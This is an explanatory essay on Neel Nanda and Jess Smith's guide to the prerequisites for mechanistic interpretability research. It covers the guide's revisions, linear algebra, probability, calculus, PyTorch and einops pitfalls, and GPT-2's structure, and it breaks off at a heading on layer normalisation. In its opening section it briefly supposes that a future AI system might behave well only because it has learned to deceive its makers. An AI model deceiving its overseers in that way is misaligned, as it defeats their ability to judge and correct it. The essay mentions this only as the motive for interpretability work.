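# Neel Nanda's "A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites"

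## What is the guide, and what problem was it meant to solve?

*A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* is an online post of about a thousand words that Neel Nanda and Jess Smith published in October 2022. It lists the mathematics, programming and machine learning that they think a newcomer needs before starting research in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research in which people try to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. The post is mostly bullet points with links to courses, books and videos. Most of the items would appear in any introductory machine learning course, but Nanda and Smith deliberately kept the list unusually short.

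A neural network learns its behaviour through training, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them over many examples until the network does its task well. The engineers then have a system that works, but no explanation of how it works. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022), Nanda compares mechanistic interpretability to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form, the machine instructions that a computer can run but a person can hardly read. He used the same comparison in an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, and added that the core of the field is taking one trained network and understanding it, even if that takes a lot of time and effort. The motive is largely safety. A future system might behave well because it shares its makers' aims or because it has learned to deceive them, and people may not be able to tell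 which from its behaviour alone.

Weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever text the network later receives. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which one can also picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model takes in text. A transformer is the neural network design behind current language models. It is a stack of layers that, in models like GPT-2, turns a sequence of tokens into a prediction of the next one. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

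In one well-known study, a language model is given a sentence in which John and Mary go to the shops and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone. The model has to supply the next word, and it predicts "Mary". Researchers traced that prediction to a circuit, a part of the network that does one understandable piece of computation. Studies like this commonly use an intervention, in which the researcher runs the model, pauses it once it has computed some activation, overwrites that activation and lets the run continue. If the prediction changes, the activation played a part in it. To do this, a researcher has to know which array of numbers to overwrite, what shape it has and what the later layers will do with it, and much of the guide's list is meant to provide that knowledge.

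Nanda was working independently when the guide appeared. He had finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, spent a year exploring AI safety through research internships, and then worked on language models at the AI company Anthropic under Chris Olah, a founder of the field. In the interview, Filan introduced him as doing his own research, producing teaching material to help build the field, and about to join DeepMind. He now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, according to his *About Me* page. MATS, in its mentor profile *Neel Nanda*, counts about 60 junior researchers who have worked with him through its fellowship. Smith's contribution to the guide is less clear. The introduction uses the plural ("our take"), but the recommendations switch to the singular and link to "my" video tutorials, which are Nanda's.

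The field's aims have changed since then. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reported that the DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

### The problem

Nanda and Smith wrote the guide for people who want to move into AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, but find the prospect intimidating. These people often see an enormous gap between what they know and what they need to know, and Nanda and Smith think they "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". As a result, people with little time or energy to spare while changing fields may spend months on unnecessary textbooks instead of research, or never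 start at all.

Nanda offers no survey evidence that newcomers overestimate the requirements; this is his impression from the people he meets. His argument that the work needs little background is the list of prerequisites itself. He had done this research both at Anthropic and on his own, so he could speak from experience about what it takes day to day. But he had also taken a mathematics degree first, and people with that training can forget how much they rely on it.

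### How the list works

The outline has four parts. Mathematics covers linear algebra, basic probability and basic calculus. Coding covers Python and NumPy, a library for handling arrays of numbers. Machine learning covers a rough grounding in the subject and PyTorch, the Python library used for most of this research. Transformers have their own part because this is where the research differs most from ordinary machine learning. An engineer who only wants a model to perform well can often treat it as a black box, but an interpretability researcher has to know every part of it and how the parts fit together.

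Nanda and Smith grade the items in that outline unevenly. Linear algebra has "core goals", a handful of ideas that the reader should understand deeply and intuitively, and "bonus" topics that are useful but that a beginner can do without. A long deep learning syllabus by the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton is also marked as a bonus, and they note that it covers much more than a newcomer strictly needs. They don't grade the probability and calculus topics, so a reader cannot tell how much time to spend on the central limit theorem, for example. The "nice-to-haves" appear only in the closing paragraph, where Nanda and Smith acknowledge that there are many more such skills but don't name any.

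In several places, Nanda also tells the reader where to stop. He suggests doing roughly the first third of a set of a hundred NumPy exercises, calls the popular fast.ai course a good introduction but more effort than necessary, and warns against going overboard with PyTorch. Readers who already believe that the requirements are endless may find these limits more useful than another recommendation.

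Nanda argues that someone who has the core prerequisites should "just jump in" without the nice-to-haves, because engaging directly with research ideas improves the remaining skills faster than working through them one by one beforehand. He makes this argument most strongly for code. A person can follow an explanation of how a program works and still fail to get one running, and Nanda thinks dealing with the unexpected practical problems is the best way to really learn coding.

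The list names concepts and links to places that teach them, but does not explain them itself. Nanda and Smith also posted the guide on LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment research appears. One reader there tried to supply the missing explanations in a comment that defined the mathematical terms. ChatGPT had written most of the comment, which was longer than the guide.

### Revisions

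Nanda published the guide on 24 October 2022, according to his index page, *Mechanistic Interpretability*. He revised it several times over the following weeks, in some cases because of readers' comments. One reader called Shaw's "the hard way" Python course outdated and in places misleading, and recommended Al Sweigart's free books instead. Nanda replied that he had learned Python about ten years earlier and had no idea which sources were good, and he edited the post. The guide now credits Zac Hatfield-Dodds for the advice.

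Another reader, Vasco Grilo, suggested copying the guide to the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. The version that Nanda and Smith posted there has the new Python advice but otherwise keeps an older text, so it shows the guide partway through its revision. To learn about transformers, they recommend reading an illustrated article and then coding and training a tiny GPT-2, borrowing from some sample scripts, which they call a good but hard exercise. For the next stage, they suggest Nanda's annotated list of favourite papers.

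The links to those sample scripts later stopped working. One reader reported this under the guide, and another found that every link in one section was out of date. Nanda told the first reader that he had not looked at the post in a while and had now updated it a bit. In the copies on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Nanda's website, the part on transformers now centres on his video tutorials, which come with a template notebook that the reader fills in and checks against ready-made tests. The revised exercise asks for a working GPT-2 and no longer mentions training one. Nanda and Smith kept, word for word, their claim that a reader who can do the exercise basically understands the transformer architecture fully.

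These revised copies open with a notice recommending another post, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, as a better starting point. Nanda published that post on 25 December 2022, and the website's copy of the guide last changed on 10 January 2023, so he probably added the notice there within about two weeks of publishing the post. He revised that copy over about eleven weeks. It still recommends a 2022 video by Andrej Karpathy as "new". The EA Forum copy has the harder exercise and no indication that Nanda recommends starting elsewhere.

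### Concrete Steps

Concrete Steps is a four-step plan, whereas the guide is a list. Each step has something to read or work through and a test of success, and a reader who can already pass the test may skip the step. The first step covers general machine learning background. The second covers the transformer, and its test is the GPT-2 notebook. In the third, the reader works through Callum McDougall's tutorials on TransformerLens, Nanda's library for inspecting language models, and should end up understanding 80% of the solutions. The fourth, which is optional, is a quick tour of the field's concepts using Nanda's glossary. The reader then picks a paper to replicate, an open problem to work on or part of the literature to explore.

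The two posts are slightly circular, since the notice on the guide refers readers to Concrete Steps, and the first step there is to read the guide. In practice, readers use the guide as a checklist within that larger plan, to find and learn the prerequisites they lack. Nanda has since superseded the plan too, with *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), which he calls his updated guide.

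To pass step one, the reader writes and trains a small network in PyTorch that recognises the handwritten digits in MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images long used as a standard first exercise in machine learning. The network is a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so it enters the network as a vector of 784 numbers. A first matrix of weights turns those into, say, 128 numbers, and a simple function sets the negative ones to zero. A second matrix turns the 128 numbers into ten scores, one for each digit, and the digit with the highest score is the network's answer. Training compares the scores with the correct digit and works out how the error would change if each of the roughly 100,000 weights moved a little. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the whole process over thousands of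 batches of images.

The digit-recognition exercise takes some linear algebra, some calculus, a measure of error from probability, and enough PyTorch to combine them. This one short program touches on most of the guide's first three parts, though it leaves out a good deal, including eigenvectors and the central limit theorem. Nanda explains that he deliberately chose a modest test because he wants readers to gain enough intuition and context to learn more, and many specialised areas of machine learning are not prerequisites for interpretability research.

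Nanda warns that it is very easy to overestimate how much general background one needs, so he advises readers in doubt to move on to interpretability itself and come back when they notice something missing. Someone with the basics can run a simple experiment on a small model within minutes, whereas ordinary machine learning experiments often take hours or days, so a wrong guess about what to skip wastes little time. Nanda wants learners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with the insides of models, and he sees no sharp line between studying a paper properly and doing research.

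The instruction depends on people noticing their gaps, and some gaps are hard to notice. Nanda warns in Concrete Steps that anyone who manipulates tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of axes) without the right tools will introduce subtle bugs, and that the most common mistake among junior researchers is to devise an elaborate explanation for a behaviour that has a simple one. Both problems are easy to miss, because code with a subtle bug still runs and an elaborate explanation can look like a discovery to the person who came up with it. To avoid the second mistake, he recommends looking for evidence against one's own hypothesis, for instance by making many small edits to the model's prompt and seeing which break the behaviour. That should catch some of the bad explanations, though a beginner may not know what the simpler explanation would be.

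When a reader asked how long the four steps take, Nanda guessed 10 to 40 hours for the machine learning prerequisites, 10 to 20 for the transformer, 10 to 20 for the software and 5 to 20 for the field's concepts. The total is 35 to 100 hours, or roughly one to two and a half weeks of full-time work. He said he was extremely uncertain about these figures and preferred to leave them out of the post because he thought someone who expected to finish in 20 hours and needed 60 to do it properly might feel bad.

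## What mathematics does the guide ask for, and where is it used?

Nanda and Smith list fifteen mathematical topics, seven of them in linear algebra. Nanda's 2025 guide still ranks linear algebra above the rest of the mathematics, because most of what a transformer does to its activations is matrix multiplication. A researcher tracing where a piece of information went therefore usually has to work out what a matrix did to a vector.

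### Linear algebra

A basis is a set of vectors that can be scaled and added to make every vector in a space in exactly one way. The usual basis of the plane is (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the vector (3, 4) is three times the first plus four times the second. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) also form a basis. Since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), the same vector has coordinates 5 and 0 in this basis. Rewriting (3, 4) as (5, 0) is a change of basis, which changes the vector's coordinates but not the vector itself.

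Interpretability researchers change basis because the coordinates a model uses may be hard for people to interpret. They look for features, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines as units of a network's representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent parts. Suppose a model represents "this text is in French" by the direction (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is 5 times that direction, but this isn't obvious from its original coordinates. In a new basis that includes the French direction, the French feature has strength 5 and the other coordinate is 0.

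A matrix is a linear map, which is a rule that turns vectors into vectors. Scaling the input scales the output by the same factor, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs. The outputs for the basis vectors therefore determine the whole map, and these outputs are the columns of the matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1) has columns (2, 0) and (1, 1), so it sends (3, 4) to 3 × (2, 0) + 4 × (1, 1) = (10, 4). The input and output can have different numbers of entries, as with the first matrix in the digit-recognition exercise, which turns 784 numbers into 128.

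Applying one linear map after another amounts to multiplying their matrices. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses this to connect layers that are far apart in a transformer. An early layer adds its result to the residual stream through one matrix, and a later layer reads from the stream through another. The product of the two matrices describes how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer reads.

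#### Spaces without a preferred basis

The remaining core goal is to think of a vector space geometrically, and to see that it need not come with a preferred basis. A blank sheet of paper has no axes until someone draws them, and any pair of axes will do. Elhage and colleagues argue that the residual stream is like this. The layers access it only through matrices, so rotating the whole stream, and all those matrices to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect the 300th number in the stream to mean anything by itself.

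A related question among the guide's bonus topics is how changing to an orthonormal basis differs from any other change of basis. The vectors of an orthonormal basis have length one and are at right angles to each other, and changing from one such basis to another amounts to a rotation or reflection. When a reader asked what the question meant, Nanda replied that rotations preserve lengths and angles, which matters because a layer reads a feature by projecting the residual stream onto a single direction, ignoring everything at right angles to it. He added that rotations preserve this projection, but not all changes of basis do.

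The projection is a dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. If the stream holds (3, 4) and the layer reads along (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the reading is still 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. Halving the first coordinate of each vector is also a change of basis, but it gives (1.5, 4) and (0.3, 0.8), and the reading falls to 0.45 + 3.2 = 3.65.

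This is consistent with Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023). *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* points out that any invertible linear transformation can be applied to the stream and still give an identical model, but the reading weights have to change to compensate. If the stream's first coordinate halves from 3 to 1.5, the weight that multiplies it has to double from 0.6 to 1.2, so that the reading is still 1.5 × 1.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. In general, if a matrix A transforms the stream, the transpose of A's inverse has to transform the reading weights. For a rotation, the transpose of the inverse is A itself, so applying A to both vectors preserves the reading. Applying other transformations to both vectors, such as a stretch, generally changes their dot product, so a researcher who compares directions by their dot products after stretching the space will get different numbers.

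Rotations have a further advantage in real transformers because they preserve a vector's length. Before a layer reads from the stream, it rescales the vector according to that length. Rotating (3, 4) leaves its length at 5, but halving the first coordinate shortens it to about 4.27, which changes the rescaling. The claim about arbitrary transformations is therefore exact only for a simplified model without rescaling.

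Elhage and colleagues tested the rotation claim by putting random rotations into the matrices of a trained model that used a version of the rescaling unaffected by rotation. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 3.02 before the change, and the rotations made only a tiny difference. Although the transformer's design gives the residual stream no preferred basis, training can leave traces of one. In a typical layer of an ordinary trained model with 200 million weights, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. The most likely cause seemed to be Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting weights during training, which treats the axes as special by setting its step size separately for each coordinate. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports that explanation with a later experiment on a model with 12 million weights, in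 which the effect disappeared when a simpler training algorithm replaced Adam.

#### Why neurons are different

Each transformer layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), like the network in the digit exercise, and its hidden numbers are the neurons. These do have a preferred basis, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately. For example, a function that sets negative numbers to zero turns (3, −4) into (3, 0). Rotating (3, −4) by 90 degrees first gives (4, 3), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −4) instead of (3, 0). Because the results differ, we can't rotate the neurons freely and compensate elsewhere in the network.

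That makes it reasonable to study neurons one by one. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the language model Llama 3.1 8B for the parts that make a verb agree with its subject. They searched both the MLP neurons and the MLP output, which a matrix has mapped back into the residual stream. The circuits they found among the neurons were about 100 times smaller than those in the output, which they attribute to the preferred basis. But a preferred basis doesn't guarantee that each neuron stands for one concept. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons.

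#### Eigenvectors

An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only scales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) sends (3, −2) to itself and (1, −1) to (2, −2), so its eigenvalues are 1 and 2.

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to find attention heads that copy. An attention head is the part of a layer that moves information from one token's position to another. For each head, they computed the matrix that describes how attending to a token changes the scores of possible next tokens. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own scores, which is roughly what copying is. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

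They acknowledge that the test can mislead, and the small matrix above is an example. Both its eigenvalues are positive, but its first column is (−1, 2), so the first token lowers its own score. They treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying and also inspected the heads by hand.

#### Singular value decomposition and rank

Eigenvectors are defined only for square matrices, while singular value decomposition (SVD) works for any matrix. SVD is also more natural for many purposes in interpretability because it separates a matrix's input directions from its output directions.

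The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. The matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8) has rank one, because every output is a multiple of (1, 2). SVD splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece takes the dot product of the input with one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. The input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The example matrix has a single piece, with input direction (0.6, 0.8), singular value about 11.18, and output direction about (0.447, 0.894), which is the direction of (1, 2). For the input (3, 4), the dot product is 5, scaling gives about 55.9, and the output is (25, 50), the same as ordinary matrix multiplication gives.

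GPT-2 Small, a popular model for this research, has 768 numbers in its residual stream at each token. When one of its attention heads moves information, its value matrix first compresses the 768 numbers at the source token to 64. Its output matrix then expands those 64 into 768 numbers to add at the destination. The product of the two matrices is 768 by 768, but its rank is at most 64 because everything passes through 64 numbers. SVD therefore splits the product into at most 64 pieces, and the product maps at least 704 independent directions in the stream to zero.

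This also saves computation. The two thin matrices hold 98,304 numbers in total, a sixth as many as their product. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping such matrices in factored form, which lets them find the eigenvalues of a 50,000 by 50,000 matrix from a 64 by 64 one.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied SVD to every head in GPT-2 Small. They looked closely at head 9.6, which helps the model answer "Mary" in the sentence about the bottle of milk. One of its singular directions separated names, which scored 3.52 on average, from words for actions like "went" and "gave", which scored −4.44. Another direction responded almost entirely to the first token of the text. Across the whole model, about 9% of the directions were enough to reproduce the original answer in 77% of cases on this task.

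It is less certain that singular directions are the model's own units. Ahmad and colleagues concede that they have no formal justification for this assumption, and there is also a mathematical reason for caution. When two singular values are equal, rotating the corresponding directions among themselves gives an equally valid decomposition. When the values are merely close, a little noise in the weights can mix the directions. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, still uses the method on the MLPs of the GPT-2 models, as a low-compute alternative to methods that train an extra network.

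### Probability

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance, such as the activation of a neuron on a token picked at random from a collection of text. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on a tenth of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its expected value is the average weighted by probability, 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5. The standard deviation measures the typical distance from that average. It is the square root of the expected squared distance, which here is √(0.1 × 4.5² + 0.9 × 0.5²) = √2.25 = 1.5.

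Researchers use expected values when they remove part of a model. Arora and colleagues mainly used mean ablation, which sets each neuron outside the proposed circuit to its average over a dataset (0.5 in the example). The more obvious method is to set neurons to 0, but 0 is an unusual value for many neurons, and the rest of the network may react to that. If the model still gets the verb right after mean ablation, the circuit was enough for the task.

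A normal distribution is a bell curve fixed by its mean and standard deviation, with about 95% of values within two standard deviations of the mean. Elhage and colleagues tested for a preferred basis by checking for departures from this distribution. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a residual stream vector should look like draws from a normal distribution. They measured kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur and equals 3 for a normal distribution. The neuron above is far from normal, with a kurtosis of about 8.1. The residual stream of an ordinary model had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

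By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent samples is approximately normal, whatever the shape of the original distribution, provided its standard deviation is finite. The standard deviation of the average is that of a single sample divided by the square root of the number of samples. Most error bars are based on this. Averaging the neuron's activation over 100 independent tokens gives a standard error of 1.5 / 10 = 0.15, so a 95% error bar extends about 0.3 either side of the average. Halving the error bar takes four times as many tokens. Neighbouring tokens in the same text are not independent, so treating them as independent makes the error bars too short.

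#### Log likelihood

The likelihood of some data under a model is the probability the model gives it. Multiplying the probabilities of thousands of tokens produces extremely small numbers, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A language model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of −ln 0.25 = ln 4, about 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. If the next token had probability 0.5, it would add 0.69 to the total. The loss of 3.02 in the rotation experiment is an average per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in twenty.

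Differences in log probability are often easier to interpret than the loss. The last step of a language model produces a score for every token, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log probabilities. Arora and colleagues compare the logits of "are" and "is" as the next token after "The parents". A difference of 2 means "are" is about 7.4 times as likely as "is" under the model, since e² ≈ 7.4. They then measure how much of that difference remains when only the circuit is left intact.

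The guide mentions "maximum value estimators", which is not a standard term. Nanda and Smith appear to mean maximum likelihood estimators. A maximum likelihood estimator picks the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. If its probability of heads is p, the log likelihood is 7 ln p + 3 ln(1 − p). Its slope, 7/p − 3/(1 − p), is zero when 7(1 − p) = 3p, so the estimate is p = 0.7. This sequence of tosses is about 2.3 times as likely with p = 0.7 as with a fair coin.

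Training a language model is the same kind of problem, because the weights that minimise the total loss also maximise the likelihood of the training text. But nobody can solve for billions of weights by algebra, so engineers use calculus to improve them in small steps.

### Calculus

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input to a function. In the digit-recognition exercise, these are the slopes of the error with respect to the weights.

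The chain rule gives the slope of a calculation with several steps by multiplying the slopes of the steps. For example, a model with a single weight w might compute h = wx and have an error of (h − 5)². With x = 3 and w = 2, h is 6 and the error is 1. The slope of the error with respect to h is 2(h − 5) = 2, and the slope of h with respect to w is x = 3, so the gradient of the error with respect to w is 2 × 3 = 6. As a check, raising w to 2.01 makes the error 1.0609, an increase of about 6 × 0.01.

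Backpropagation extends this to many layers. Add a second weight v = 0.5, so that the model's output is y = vh and its error is (y − 5)². Now y is 3 and the error is 4. Working backwards from the error:

- The slope with respect to y is 2(3 − 5) = −4.
- The slope with respect to v is −4 × h = −24.
- The slope with respect to h is −4 × v = −2.
- The slope with respect to w is −2 × x = −6.

The last line reuses the slope for h, and a longer network would continue in the same way, so a single backward pass gives the slope for every weight. When a number affects the error by several routes, as the residual stream does, its total slope is the sum of the slopes along those routes. Nanda and Smith mean this when they call backpropagation "just the chain rule on multivariate functions".

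Interpretability researchers also use gradients outside training, to estimate what would happen if they overwrote an activation. This saves them from running a separate experiment for each of the model's many thousands of neurons. In the example, the slope for h is −2, so lowering h from 6 to 5.9 should raise the error by about 0.2, and the actual increase is 0.2025. The estimate can be badly wrong for large changes. For example, setting h to 0 should raise the error by 12, but the error actually rises by 21, from 4 to 25.

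Integrated gradients, a standard remedy, averages the slope over the whole change. As h goes from 6 to 0, the slope moves steadily from −2 to −5, so the average is −3.5. Multiplying that by the change in h, −6, gives 21, the correct answer. Arora and colleagues needed ten backward passes to approximate this average in a real model. They got better results from RelP, which replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations when calculating slopes and needs only one pass. Using RelP, they found about 200 neurons that almost fully accounted for the model's behaviour on the verb task.

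### Resources, and what can wait

For linear algebra, Nanda and Smith suggest either a video series or a textbook, without mentioning how different the two are. 3Blue1Brown's *Linear Algebra* (2016) explains the subject with animations in sixteen short chapters. It covers all four core goals, along with dot products and eigenvectors, but has no chapter on SVD. The order matters because, as 3Blue1Brown warns, confusion about eigenvectors usually comes from a weak grasp of earlier topics such as linear transformations and change of basis.

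Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right* is for mathematics majors and graduate students taking a second course in the subject. Its only formal prerequisite is "suitable mathematical maturity", which in practice means being comfortable with proofs. It includes SVD and leaves determinants to the end, and the fourth edition is free online. According to the American Institute of Mathematics catalogue, the book has 390 pages, more than 750 exercises and few applications, and solutions are available only to instructors. That makes it a demanding choice for someone studying alone.

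The videos suit the guide's stated aim of deep intuition much better than Axler does, and they are the better starting point for most newcomers. They don't teach calculation, so it helps to work small examples by hand and then repeat them in code. Axler is for readers who enjoy proofs or keep running into questions the videos don't answer. The mathematics list has no resources for probability or calculus, although the Karpathy video listed under machine learning explains neural networks.

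First projects differ in how much of this mathematics they use. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes about 20 hours of work for an application to Nanda's MATS stream, in which the applicant intervened on neuron activations in a small Google model and compared them across prompts. A project like that requires knowing what a neuron's basis is, how matrices act on vectors, and how to take averages and compare log probabilities. Gradients become necessary when there are too many neurons to test individually. The dot product is essential, although Nanda and Smith don't list it.

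Eigenvectors and SVD can wait until a project analyses weight matrices directly, which sometimes happens early. *An induction head in disguise*, a small project on a model that reads text one character at a time, began by using eigenvalues to look for a copying head. Maximum likelihood can also wait if the reader understands the loss. A beginner doesn't need to prove the central limit theorem, but should know how to calculate an error bar before reporting any result averaged over a few dozen prompts.

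## What programming and transformer knowledge does it ask for?

The coding part of the guide goes from basic Python to NumPy arrays to one small model in PyTorch. The transformer part is harder and ends with the reader writing a working GPT-2.

### From Python to a first model

Nanda and Smith think there are many good Python courses and no clear best one, so they pass on recommendations from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a co-author of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. He suggests Al Sweigart's *Automate the Boring Stuff* followed by *Beyond the Basic Stuff*, or *Think Python* for readers who prefer a traditional textbook. All three are free online. He also objected to Shaw's *Learn Python the Hard Way*, asking why anyone would want to learn the hard way instead of the best way. Another commenter agreed about Shaw but preferred Pybites, a site with 300 to 400 exercises that require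 learners to read documentation or search for answers. This is good practice for research code, but finishing every exercise goes well beyond what the guide asks for.

The next step is the first third of a set of 100 NumPy exercises. The early ones are small tasks, such as creating a vector of zeros or multiplying two matrices. Nanda and Smith give "bonus points" for doing the exercises in PyTorch, which handles arrays in much the same way but can also calculate gradients.

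The goal for PyTorch is to run a linear regression on a GPU in Google Colab. Linear regression fits a straight line, y = wx + b, by adjusting w and b to reduce the error. A GPU is a chip that does many multiplications at once, and Colab gives anyone with a browser access to one. A problem this small hardly needs a GPU, but the reader learns to move both the model and the data onto it, since PyTorch raises an error if they are on different devices.

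### A bug that raises no error

Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and the targets are 2, 4 and 6, so the correct line is y = 2x. A linear layer in PyTorch typically returns its predictions with shape (3, 1) (three rows and one column), while the targets may be a plain vector of shape (3). Subtracting one from the other then produces a 3 by 3 array instead of the expected three errors.

The cause is broadcasting, which automatically stretches tensors to matching shapes. PyTorch's *Broadcasting semantics* explains that the library compares the sizes of two tensors axis by axis, starting from the last, and accepts each pair of sizes if they are equal, one of them is 1, or one is missing. Here it treats the targets as having shape (1, 3) and stretches both tensors to 3 by 3, so every prediction is paired with every target.

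If the model is already perfect, all the errors should be zero. Instead the rows of the array are (0, −2, −4), (2, 0, −2) and (4, 2, 0), and the mean squared error is 48/9, or about 5.33. Training then makes the model worse. Because the calculation compares each prediction with all three targets, the error is lowest when the model predicts their average, 4, for every input. The program still runs, and the error falls to 8/3, or about 2.67, as the line goes flat.

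PyTorch's built-in function for mean squared error warns about this mismatch, but people can misread the warning. In the forum thread *User warning incorrect target size. Sizes appear to be correct*, someone printed both shapes in their training loop, found them identical, and added that the model was training perfectly fine. The mismatch was in a second loop, which measured the error on held-out data. The program used that error to decide when to stop training and which version of the model to keep, so the bug could have affected both decisions. A reader who writes the subtraction by hand gets no warning unless they have switched one on.

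### What einops and einsum prevent

Nanda and Smith insist on two tools for handling tensors, and warn that anyone who works without them "will hurt" themselves. Einops is a library for rearranging tensors, and einsum is a function for multiplying them. Both let the programmer label the axes instead of remembering their order. Rogozhnikov argues in *Einops* that some common operations have too few checks and can break a tensor's structure without anyone noticing.

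Splitting a token's numbers among attention heads is an example. Take two tokens, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8), and two heads. The first head should receive (1, 2) from the first token and (5, 6) from the second. PyTorch's `reshape` can turn this 2 by 4 tensor into one with axes for head, token and number, but it keeps the numbers in reading order. The first head then receives (1, 2) and (3, 4), both from the first token. The shape is exactly right and the contents are wrong. The einops version is:

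`rearrange(x, 'token (head d) -> head token d', head=2)`

The parentheses mean that each token's numbers consist of one block per head, and the library splits and reorders them. It also checks the number of axes and any sizes the programmer specifies. The einops documentation contrasts this with writing the shapes in comments, which go out of date and don't prevent mistakes.

Einops can fix the regression too. `rearrange(predictions, 'batch 1 -> batch')` turns shape (3, 1) into (3) and raises an error if the second axis has any size other than 1. But the programmer has to think to add that line, because the subtraction is still ordinary PyTorch.

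For multiplication, the usual example is attention, in which each head takes the dot product of a "query" vector at one token with a "key" vector at another. The einops library has its own version of einsum that allows whole words as axis names:

`einsum(queries, keys, 'batch query head d, batch key head d -> batch head query key')`

The function multiplies matching entries and sums over any axis that is missing after the arrow. Here that axis is `d`, so the result is one dot product for every pair of tokens, in every head and every text. With one text of ten tokens and twelve heads, the result has shape (1, 12, 10, 10). The programmer doesn't have to work out which axes to swap before multiplying. If each query has 64 numbers and each key has 32, the code stops with an error.

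Other mistakes still go undetected. The names describe positions in the pattern and aren't attached to the tensors, so passing the keys first and the queries second transposes the scores without raising an error. PyTorch's *torch.einsum* also allows axes with the same name to differ in size if one of them is 1, so broadcasting can hide a mistake.

Typing errors are another risk. In *It's All Just Vectorization*, Fervers, Bullinger and colleagues (2026) show a matrix multiplication, `ij,jk->ik`, mistyped as `ij,ik->ik`. If the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the second has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the correct product is the first matrix unchanged. The mistyped version sums each row of the first matrix before multiplying, and returns rows (3, 0) and (0, 7). They also note that turning attention scores into weights and hiding later tokens still depend on the order of the axes, because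 einsum and einops don't cover those operations. Their own notation, einx, covers both and rejects the typing error, but it is much less widely used.

Einops and einsum are still worth learning early, because they catch some common mistakes and make others easier to spot. It also helps to test code with a different size for every axis, since the mistyped multiplication above runs only because the matrices are square.

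### GPT-2 from token to prediction

Interpretability researchers need a detailed knowledge of the architecture, partly because the fastest implementation of a model is often a poor way to understand it. Most code joins the outputs of a layer's attention heads end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that splitting this matrix into one block per head and adding up the heads' separate contributions gives the same output. A researcher who knows this can remove one head's contribution and keep the others.

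GPT-2 Small is the smallest of the four models that Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. It has 12 layers and can process up to 1,024 tokens at a time. The paper lists 117 million parameters, but the model's matrices and vectors contain about 124 million, the figure people now use.

The model first splits a text such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bottle of milk to" into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Frequent words get their own token, while rarer ones are split into several. A token usually includes the space before a word, so "Mary" at the start of a text and "Mary" in the middle are different tokens. A researcher comparing the model's scores for two names therefore has to check that each name is a single token.

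The embedding turns each token into a vector by looking up its row in a matrix. The matrix has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, and 768 is the width of the residual stream. The model adds a second vector for the token's position, and the sum is the starting value of the residual stream. Without position vectors, the model would have much less information about word order.

#### Layer normalisation

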